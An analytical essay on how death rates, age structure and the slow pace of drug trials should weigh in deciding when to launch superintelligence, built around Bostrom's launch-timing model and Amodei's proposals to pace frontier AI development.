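# How mortality and age should weigh in choosing the pace of AI development

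## The choice of pace and the facts about death that bear on it

The pace of AI development is how quickly developers build more capable AI systems and how quickly people put those systems to wide use. Much of the argument about it concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including medical research. Such a system might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but it might also kill everyone.

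Those two possibilities create a trade-off. If developers launch superintelligence soon, they will have done less safety research and will run a higher risk of killing everyone. If they wait, that risk falls, provided the safety work succeeds, but more of the people now alive die of ordinary causes before any cure arrives. Without a medical breakthrough, everyone alive today will die, and the old will mostly die well before the young. How much should these facts speed up or slow down work on the most capable AI?

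"Launch" here means the full deployment of superintelligence, treated as a single moment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same simplification in his mathematical model of the trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He grants that advances and releases may really come gradually, but expects the main considerations to still apply.

### Building, deployment and who controls them

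A laboratory can finish a powerful system well before anyone puts it to wide use, so a policy can delay deployment without delaying construction. For many settings of the model, Bostrom favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

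Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow the building of AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wants this even though he feels the pull of the mortality argument strongly. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes of a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

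Laboratories have the most direct control over the pace, since they decide what to train and when to release it. Chen (2026) reported Amodei's proposal on 12 September in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, and White (2026) reported two days later in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed it. A company that slows down alone has reason to worry that its rivals will not. Amodei gives a similar reason for building AI at all, which is that abstaining might leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

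Governments could bind every company in their territory at once. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking towards them. Mowshowitz goes through five such principles in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), including evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Policymakers had not agreed on a response when White surveyed their reactions in September, and in early December the slowdown still depended on proposals and voluntary measures.

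A treaty could reach further than any national law. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence after a very long delay.

### How many people die, and at what ages

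Bostrom puts the toll of ordinary death at 170,000 people a day. That matches the United Nations figures republished by the website Statistics Times (2025), which show 62.4 million deaths in 2024, or about 171,000 a day, rising to 63.6 million in 2026, or about 174,000 a day. These figures come from the UN's 2024 projections, which are still current. Our World in Data expects the next update to its *Population & Demography* page in July 2027.

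Annual deaths are rising mainly because the population is growing and ageing. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. It also projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or later, up from 17% in 1995.

The world's population is still fairly young. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives a population of 8.30 billion and a median age of 31.1, and *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, puts the share aged 65 or over at 10.6%. Bostrom estimates the average person's remaining life by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounds the result to 40 years.

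That is somewhat low, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die in childhood, and a 31-year-old has already survived childhood. In the UN life table reproduced by the website GeoRank, a 31-year-old can expect to live another 47 years, to 78. The average remaining life expectancy of everyone now alive, calculated by age group, is about 45 years.

An average of 45 years covers people in very different positions. The mortality hazard is the chance per year that a living person dies. At age 60 the world figure is 1.03%, so about 10 of every 1,000 people who turn 60 die before they turn 61. The table below gives GeoRank's world figures for 2026 and US figures for 2023 from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. The last three columns follow from GeoRank's survival odds, assuming death rates stay as they are.

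| Age | Yearly chance of death, world | US men | US women | Years left, world | Dead within 10 years | Within 20 | Within 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 57 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 40 | 0.24% | 0.31% | 0.16% | 39 | 3% | 10% | 23% |
| 60 | 1.03% | 1.13% | 0.69% | 22 | 15% | 41% | 78% |
| 80 | 5.86% | 5.56% | 4.12% | 8.5 | 63% | 97% | nearly 100% |

Worldwide, the risk of dying in a given year doubles a little faster than every nine years from age 40 onwards. An 80-year-old is about 45 times as likely to die this year as a 20-year-old. Most people who are now 80 would therefore die during a ten-year delay, while very few who are now 20 would.

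Roughly 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, 17% during a twenty-year delay and 27 or 28% during a thirty-year delay. These estimates are based on UN projections republished by Statistics Times, which add up to 696 million deaths from 2027 to 2036 (8.4% of today's population), 1.51 billion over twenty years (18%) and 2.45 billion over thirty (29.5%). The estimates are lower because they leave out the deaths of people not yet born, many of them infants. The projections already allow for falling death rates, but not for a medical revolution.

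### Measuring risk and delay on one scale

Mortality hazard and life expectancy are two ways of describing the same thing. If the hazard stays constant at *h* per year, the share of people still alive after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the average remaining life is 1/*h*. A constant hazard of 2% a year gives an average remaining life of 50 years.

Bostrom uses this relation to describe a world in which medicine has defeated ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries face a hazard of about 0.07% a year, and someone who kept that hazard for life would live 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. (The US hazard at age 20, averaged over men and women, is nearer 0.084%, which gives about 1,200 years.)

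The formula is less reliable for the period before a launch, because the real hazard of death rises steeply with age. If people had 40 years left on average and the hazard were constant, it would be 2.5% a year, and 22% of people now alive would die within ten years and 39% within twenty. The UN figures imply 8% and 17%. Bostrom's timing model assumes a constant hazard before launch, which makes a short wait look deadlier than it would be, since most people are still young enough to survive it.

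Catastrophe risk, often called p(doom), is the other side of the trade-off. It is the probability that a launch kills everyone. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% risk amounts to 830 million expected deaths, or about thirteen years of ordinary deaths at the 2026 rate. Comparing the number of deaths can mislead because it ignores how many years each person loses. Ordinary deaths fall mostly on people with few years left by present standards, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children. But if a successful launch would give everyone who reached it centuries more life, an 80-year-old who dies a year before the launch loses nearly as much as a child does.

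Counting years of life instead of people helps, and many analysts also multiply each year by a weight for its quality. The result is measured in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so ten years in poor health at a weight of 0.7 come to 7 QALYs. Analysts can also use the weight to represent the hope that life after a launch would be better than life now. In one version of the model, Bostrom makes it twice as good, so ten years of life after a launch count as much as twenty years of life now.

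Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a year of life today. People discount for several reasons, but Bostrom includes only pure time preference, which is caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. The mortality hazard already includes the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, so discounting for that chance would count it twice.

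### Whose lives count

None of these measures determines whose years to count. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people, and many versions count only people who already exist. On such a view, a catastrophe is terrible because 8.3 billion people lose the rest of their lives.

An impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people, even if their existence depends on what people choose now. It therefore includes the loss of every later generation in the harm of a catastrophe, a loss that a delay of a few decades would not cause.

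Both person-affecting and impersonal views have variants that change the result. Bostrom's paper covers only the person-affecting side, and he leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so its conclusions concern what would be good for people alive today.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Opponents of fast development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom cites Hunt and Yampolskiy, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as examples. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has a 17% chance of dying on the first trigger pull. Anyone who uses the comparison assumes that a player who puts the gun down walks away unharmed, and that the game offers nothing worth the risk. If both assumptions hold, a 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone is plainly too high.

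Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. With surgery, the patient may die during the operation but could gain many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

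The surgery analogy assumes that the operation can cure the disease. It also works best for a patient who is close to death, and most people are not. The average person now alive has about 45 years left, and a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying this year is about 1 in 800, has good reason to wait for a better surgeon. An 80-year-old fits the analogy more closely, though even that person can expect eight or nine more years. The patient also consents to the surgery and risks only one life, while an AI launch would expose people of all ages to the risk at once, without each person's consent.

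The roulette analogy is also misleading because the number of bullets is fixed before the game starts. Amodei rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the size of the risk depends on how developers build their systems and how societies govern them. This counts against treating p(doom) as fixed, but it doesn't support haste, since careful work can lower the risk only if there is time to do it.

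Much of the disagreement between the two comparisons depends on who counts as the patient. Every living person has a fatal condition, so someone who counts only living people has reason to think like the heart patient. Humanity as a whole has no such condition, since the UN projects 132.5 million births and 63.6 million deaths in 2026 and does not expect deaths to exceed births until 2084. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, an early launch looks more like an operation on a patient who could safely wait, unless another danger, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, is likely to end the species first.

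## Whether advanced AI would lengthen lives, and how soon

The mortality argument for speed assumes that earlier superintelligence would bring earlier cures. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, AI advocates replied that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines. That is true only if AI finds treatments that work, and people then test, approve and manufacture them and get them to patients who are still alive. Greater intelligence would shorten some of these steps much more than others.

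### Amodei's forecast

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

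Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He argues that the discoveries depend on skill, because the same few people make many of them and they often come long after they became possible. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

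He stops at a factor of ten because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He is very sceptical that even powerful AI could achieve a century of progress in one year.

Clinical trials worry him less. He argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He expects equally effective treatments to take about a year each.

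The vaccines are a favourable example because people were catching COVID all the time, so the trials could show a difference within months. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might work just as well, but researchers would still have to wait for the untreated group to fall ill. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but not the time the disease takes to develop.

Amodei expects AI to cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method for these forecasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him giving AI's great benefits as one reason to reject a pause.

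### What drug trials have found so far

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in a leading pharmaceutical journal, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". According to Primack and Rychlewski, its main finding is that AI has become good at identifying candidate drugs, but that these face the same obstacle as any others, which is proving that they work in patients. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got past the middle stage of testing.

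Companies test a new drug in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical figures from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I checks safety in 20 to 100 people over several months, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase II looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients over up to two years, and about 33% move on. Phase III compares the drug with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and 25 to 30% move on to review. At these rates, about 6 in 100 drugs that start Phase I reach the regulator.

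AI could greatly increase the number of successful treatments even without shortening trials. If it could reliably predict which drugs would work in people, the same hospitals and volunteers could yield up to sixteen times as many. There is little sign of this so far. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-derived drugs succeed more often than others in Phase I but may lose that advantage later. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond an early trial. Recursion found its drug for a neurovascular condition safe but could show little evidence of benefit, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

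The most encouraging case is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The developers' paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that choosing a candidate for preclinical work took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the industry norm as three to five years.

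*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase IIa trial. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 adults to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group, more than the roughly 80 millilitres that doctors regard as meaningful, and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* says this result still needs confirming. Each group had only about 18 people, and a 12-week trial of that size cannot show whether patients live longer.

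A larger trial began in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, it will give about 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years at the start of a process that usually takes ten years, according to Fortune, or up to fifteen, according to Bilodeau, but years of testing are still required.

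AI has also helped design proteins. Generate Biomedicines used it to make an antibody for severe asthma bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. Two Phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, should report in late 2028 or early 2029. The best-known success in this area, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. But according to the critical review in the Timmerman Report, the data on protein structure suited AI unusually well, and the data are much poorer for most of the problems that decide whether a drug helps patients. A molecule can bind perfectly to its target and still fail because blocking that target does not stop the disease.

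No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for a rival drug, and that the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027. The company Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 using physics simulations and machine learning, but Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

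These drugs have added few, if any, years to human life. They also tell us little about what current AI can discover, because they came from much older systems. A drug that AI designs today would not normally reach patients until the 2030s, unless it worked so well that regulators hurried it through. The trials so far don't refute Amodei's forecast, which concerns much stronger AI, but they confirm that testing is the slow part of drug development.

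### Manufacture and access

Amodei is optimistic about what happens after approval because societies usually adopt new medicines, but this is truer of rich countries. Combination drugs for HIV became standard there in 1996, yet few Africans with the virus received them before 2004. Most deaths occur outside rich countries, so access to new medicines could matter as much as their discovery.

How easily a treatment can reach people depends heavily on its form. Factories can produce pills in bulk and ship them almost anywhere. Cell therapies such as CAR-T, in which technicians remove a patient's immune cells and alter them to attack a cancer, need specialised facilities and trained staff. AI could help to design cheaper processes and plan distribution, but people still have to build and pay for the factories and clinics. Amodei himself says that eradicating infectious disease everywhere would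 depend on poverty and inequality.

### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compares medicine for old people to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. Each mole is a different disease, and as people live longer, more moles come up, and faster. A 75-year-old cured of cancer still has the heart and brain of a 75-year-old.

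The table below shows what this means for a 60-year-old. It starts from the worldwide 1.03% chance of dying at that age and assumes that the chance doubles every eight years, which roughly reproduces today's remaining life expectancy of 22 years.

| What medicine achieves | Average years left at 60 |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 22 |
| Cures a disease that causes one death in six at every age | 23 |
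| Prevents half of all deaths at every age | 28 |
| Prevents nine in ten deaths at every age | 45 |
| Halves the speed of ageing from 60 onwards | 32 |
| Stops ageing at 60 | 97 |
| Restores the death rate of a 20-year-old, permanently | about 770 |

Cancer causes roughly one death in six worldwide, so curing it would give the average 60-year-old less than two extra years. Even preventing nine deaths in ten would raise the average age at death only to about 105. Reaching Amodei's figure of 150 would therefore require medicine to slow ageing itself, as he recognises.

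Olshansky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed almost everywhere. In these populations, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently can expect to reach 100. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, the researchers calculated that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut in mortality. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing most of today's major causes of death.

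Later studies also find a slowdown. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports that the average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 0.23 years before 2011 to 0.15 years from 2011 to 2019. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six forecasting methods to estimate how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year for people born between 1900 and 1938. The forecast gain for those born later is 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no birth year is forecast to reach a life expectancy of 100.

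This is weaker evidence against radical life extension than it might seem, because more than half of the slowdown that Andrade and colleagues found comes from mortality among children under five. Medicine has already prevented most deaths at that age in rich countries and cannot repeat that gain. In their analysis of Switzerland, people over 60 account for only 5% of the slowdown. Demographers have also been wrong about limits before. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, many thought in the 1960s that mortality had little further to fall, but deaths from heart disease then dropped sharply.

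Another reason for caution about these trends is that nobody tried to slow ageing during the period they cover. William Mair, who studies the molecular biology of ageing, makes this point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), and adds that past data cannot show whether a new kind of treatment would work. Olshansky himself concludes that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow biological ageing.

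Scientists can slow aging in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms, and that epigenetic reprogramming, which resets cells towards a younger state, lengthened the remaining lives of old animals. People may respond less well than worms. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* doubts that reprogramming or any other leading proposal could let people live as long as they like. Its co-author A. M. Shorrocks, a cancer biologist, stresses how hard it would be to get the balance right when reprogramming cells throughout the body.

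Testing a treatment for ageing would be slow even if the treatment worked. Mair says that definitively establishing whether eating less slows human ageing would take a lifelong study of hundreds of people. Amodei proposes using a reliable biological marker of ageing, so that researchers could see within a few years whether a treatment was working. But they would first have to show that changing the marker postpones death, which would also take time.

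However, a first treatment that gave a 60-year-old ten more years would also give researchers ten more years to produce the next one, so it would not need to deliver 150 years by itself. de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass that modest success in life extension could lead to far larger gains. Amodei uses the same idea when he suggests that most people now alive might eventually live as long as they want, although he doesn't consider this guaranteed.

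### The toll of a one-year delay

About 62 million people die each year, and delaying superintelligence by a year would account for only some of those deaths. To estimate how many, we can multiply the total by the chance that the launch is safe and AI then produces life-saving treatments, and by the share of the dying whom those treatments would save if they came a year earlier.

Slow distribution does not by itself reduce the second number. If treatments always took ten years to spread around the world, a year's delay in AI would push the whole schedule back by a year, and the extra deaths would be spread over that decade. But the share does fall for people whom no treatment could save, for people who would never receive one, and where something other than AI determines when treatment arrives. If a district has to wait until 2045 for its first hospital, a one-year delay in AI may make no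 difference to the patients there.

Suppose there is an even chance of a good outcome. Suppose also that the treatments could save 80% of the dying, but that when treatment arrives depends on AI for only half of those people. The share is then 40%, and the expected toll is 62 million × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 12 million deaths. The table compares this with the toll under other assumptions. All the assumptions are illustrative.

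| Assumptions | Chance of a good outcome | Share saved by earlier treatment | Expected deaths from a one-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper limit | 100% | 100% | 62 million |
| Optimistic | 80% | 80% | 40 million |
| Moderate | 50% | 40% | 12 million |
| Pessimistic | 20% | 10% | 1.2 million |

Twelve million is still a very large number, roughly 34,000 people for each day of delay, but it is only a fifth of the usual figure. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, most of these people would gain years or a few decades rather than centuries.

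The difference can change a decision. Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. Lowering the risk by one point saves 83 million lives in expectation. If all 696 million ordinary deaths in the decade are counted against the ten-year delay, it loses more than eight times as many lives as it saves. Under the moderate assumptions it loses about 140 million, less than twice as many as it saves, and under the pessimistic ones it saves more than it loses.

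### Longer lives without superintelligence

If people could get much of the medical benefit by other means, there would be less reason to hurry. One proposal is to speed up specialised medical AI, such as AlphaFold, while slowing down the general systems that cause most of the worry.

Barnett doubts that this would work. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for health than general-purpose AI agents that can replace human workers in many jobs. He argues that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they need liquid helium and no industry yet made it on a large scale. In his view, better medical AI alone would likewise fail to reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's. He also thinks general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger and keep all the benefit.

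The record of drug trials gives Barnett some support. Bijan Salehizadeh, a biotech investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, says the largest costs come from running Phase II and III trials, where companies must negotiate with hundreds of sites, enrol patients and monitor the data. A protein model can do none of that, but a capable general agent might do much of it, though it would not have to be superintelligent. Barnett's argument also weakens his own side's case, because if cures depend on new industries as well as new ideas, they will take longer to arrive after a launch, and a year's head start for AI may bring them forward by less than a year.

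Ordinary public health could achieve more than the forecasts suggest. In 2014 the richest 1% of American women lived to 89, about 10 years longer than the poorest 1%, and the richest 1% of men lived to 87, about 15 years longer than the poorest. Matt Kaeberlein, a researcher on ageing, estimates that healthy habits and a healthy environment could add about two decades of life if everyone had them. That is close to what the 60-year-old in the table would gain from preventing nine deaths in ten. It needs no new drug, but nobody knows how to get everyone to live that way.

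In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Both men agreed that this would take a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of the century, and Austad still expects one. Bostrom notes that even a partial success would lower death rates, so fewer people would die during a longer wait for AI. He adds that technical progress against ageing has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

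Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that preservation methods have been good enough for decades, but almost nobody signs up. Nobody has revived a preserved person, and doing so might require superintelligence. If the preservation works, though, patients could wait a century as easily as a decade, so their deaths would no longer be a reason to hurry AI development.

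## How much risk and how long a wait would maximise life expectancy

Bostrom's working paper calculates which launch date would give the people now alive the most years of life on average. He assumes that a successful launch would bring the cures, though the record of drug trials leaves this uncertain. His basic model counts every year equally, and he leaves discounting, quality of life and risk aversion for later versions.

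### Launch now or never

Suppose that people must either launch superintelligence today or give it up for good. If they give it up, the average person has 40 years left. If they launch, either everyone dies at once or medicine improves so much that the average person has 1,400 years left. With a catastrophe risk of *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97.1%, which is therefore the break-even risk. In general:

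break-even risk = 1 − (years left without a launch ÷ years left after a successful launch)

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that people keep the low mortality rate of healthy young adults for life. Under that assumption, the survival figures for ages 20 to 25 in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) imply about 840 years for men and 2,260 for women.

These differences barely affect the break-even risk, which stays between 95% and 98%. Bostrom wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where he posted the paper, that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily as an illustration. He considers it conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young adults.

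Whether a launch would end ageing at all matters much more. The table applies the formula to several possible outcomes, assuming in each case 40 years of life left without a launch.

| What a successful launch achieves | Average years left | Break-even risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five extra years | 45 | 11% |
| Twenty extra years | 60 | 33% |
| Lifespans of about 150, as Amodei forecasts | 120 | 67% |
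| The death rate of young American men, permanently | 840 | 95% |
| Bostrom's main assumption | 1,400 | 97% |

In Bostrom's 20-year case, medicine fails to treat the underlying processes of ageing. Even then, launching at a 30% risk would lengthen the average life.

### Why 97% is not a risk to accept

Launching at a risk of 97% gives the average person 42 years, compared with 40 if no one ever launches. If safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, waiting about 16 years would raise the average to about 780. Even someone who cared only about life expectancy should therefore refuse to launch at 97%.

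Bostrom's tables label these figures "acceptable" risk, but he wrote in the LessWrong discussion that calling 97% acceptable could be highly misleading, because the simple model ignores how the years are distributed and whether people value later years less than earlier ones.

Bostrom allows catastrophe risk to mean the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that the model therefore gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology proceed, even if the expected outcomes match, and that some people object to such unequal results. Both replies rely on something other than life expectancy, so they support the reader's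 view that we cannot judge which risks are acceptable by life expectancy alone.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice. He notes that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the model even at a risk of 95%. This happens when safety work achieves little or nothing, so waiting gains nothing and the choice is again between launching now and never launching. Launching then gives 70 years on average instead of 40. Haggstrom predicts that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, most people's preferences differ greatly from those in the model.

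### The best time to launch

To find the best date, Bostrom lets catastrophe risk fall with time. The model has four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before a launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
- *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.
- *p*₀ is the catastrophe risk of launching today.
- *r* is the speed at which safety work lowers that risk, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Safety progress of 10% a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.105.

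Life expectancy with a launch after *t* years is then:

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the average number of years people live before the launch. The second term is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years of life that follow.

The best date is when another year of waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 50% and each year of safety work cuts it by a tenth. One more year would lower it to 45%. That adds 5% of 1,400 years, or 70 years per person, and people also live through the extra year itself. But 2.5% of them die during it, and each loses a 50% chance of 1,400 years, which is an average loss of 17.5 years across everyone. Waiting gains 71 years and loses 17.5, so it is clearly better.

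The balance changes as the risk falls. Safety work has less risk left to remove, while people who die before the launch lose more, because it would probably have succeeded. At a risk of 18.6%, the gain and the loss are both about 28 years, and it is time to launch. In symbols, the two sides balance at a risk *p* where:

*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)

On the left are the gains from safety work and from living through the waiting time. On the right is the loss from deaths. Solving for *p* gives the launch-now threshold:

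launch-now threshold = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If today's risk is already below the threshold, the best wait is zero. If it is higher, the best wait is the time it takes to fall that far:

best wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the risk starts at 50% and progress cuts it by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years maximises life expectancy. In the model, 21% of people die during that time, but the launch then has an 81% chance of success instead of 50%. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 50% to 64%, and average life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910.

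If safety progress is 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so at a risk of 50% it is best to launch at once. Waiting another year would add about eight years to life expectancy, seven from cutting the risk by half a percentage point and one from the year itself, but deaths during the wait would subtract 17.5 years. If progress is 50% a year, the threshold is 3.4%. The risk falls from 50% to that level in 3.9 years, and launching then gives a life expectancy of about 1,230 years.

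The table gives the best wait for several starting risks. It follows Bostrom's published results, with one correction. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, he lists 14.3 years, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that the formula gives 31.4 years.

| Safety progress per year | Launch-now threshold | Best wait from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
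| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Once waiting is worthwhile, the best level of risk at which to launch doesn't depend on the starting risk. With progress of 10% a year, life expectancy is highest if launch happens when the risk reaches 18.6%, whether it started at 50% or 95%, though the wait is longer from 95%.

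### Why slow and fast progress both favour an early launch

At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if safety progress is below about 2.3% a year. The best wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when progress is about 7.5% a year, and it gets shorter as progress gets faster. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the launch becomes hardly any safer. Very fast progress removes nearly all the risk within a year or two, so waiting longer would reduce it little further.

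An early launch is much safer when safety research makes fast progress. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, life expectancy is highest when people launch after 1.7 years, at a risk of 1%. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, they do best to launch immediately at a risk of 50%, because no later date in the model gives a higher life expectancy. Outside the model, they could try to make safety research more effective. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% a year would add about 210 years to life expectancy, far more than they could gain by choosing a slightly better date.

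The exact launch date has little effect on life expectancy in the model. In the case where the best wait is 9.4 years, waiting either five or 15 years would give a life expectancy of about 875 years instead of 910. But launching after five years would carry a catastrophe risk of about 30%, compared with about 10% after 15. Someone with any other reason to avoid a catastrophe could therefore choose the later, much safer launch while losing little life expectancy.

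### Actual death rates and gradual deployment

The constant hazard of 2.5% a year exaggerates early deaths, which makes the best wait too short. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, using actual death rates instead lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 17 and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 9%.

Even with safety progress of 1% a year, launching immediately would no longer be best. A year of safety work would lower the risk by half a percentage point. About 0.8% of people would die during that year, each losing a 50% chance of a long life, for a total loss of 0.4 points. The gain from waiting would be small, but the model's clearest case for launching at a high risk depends on overstating how many people die soon.

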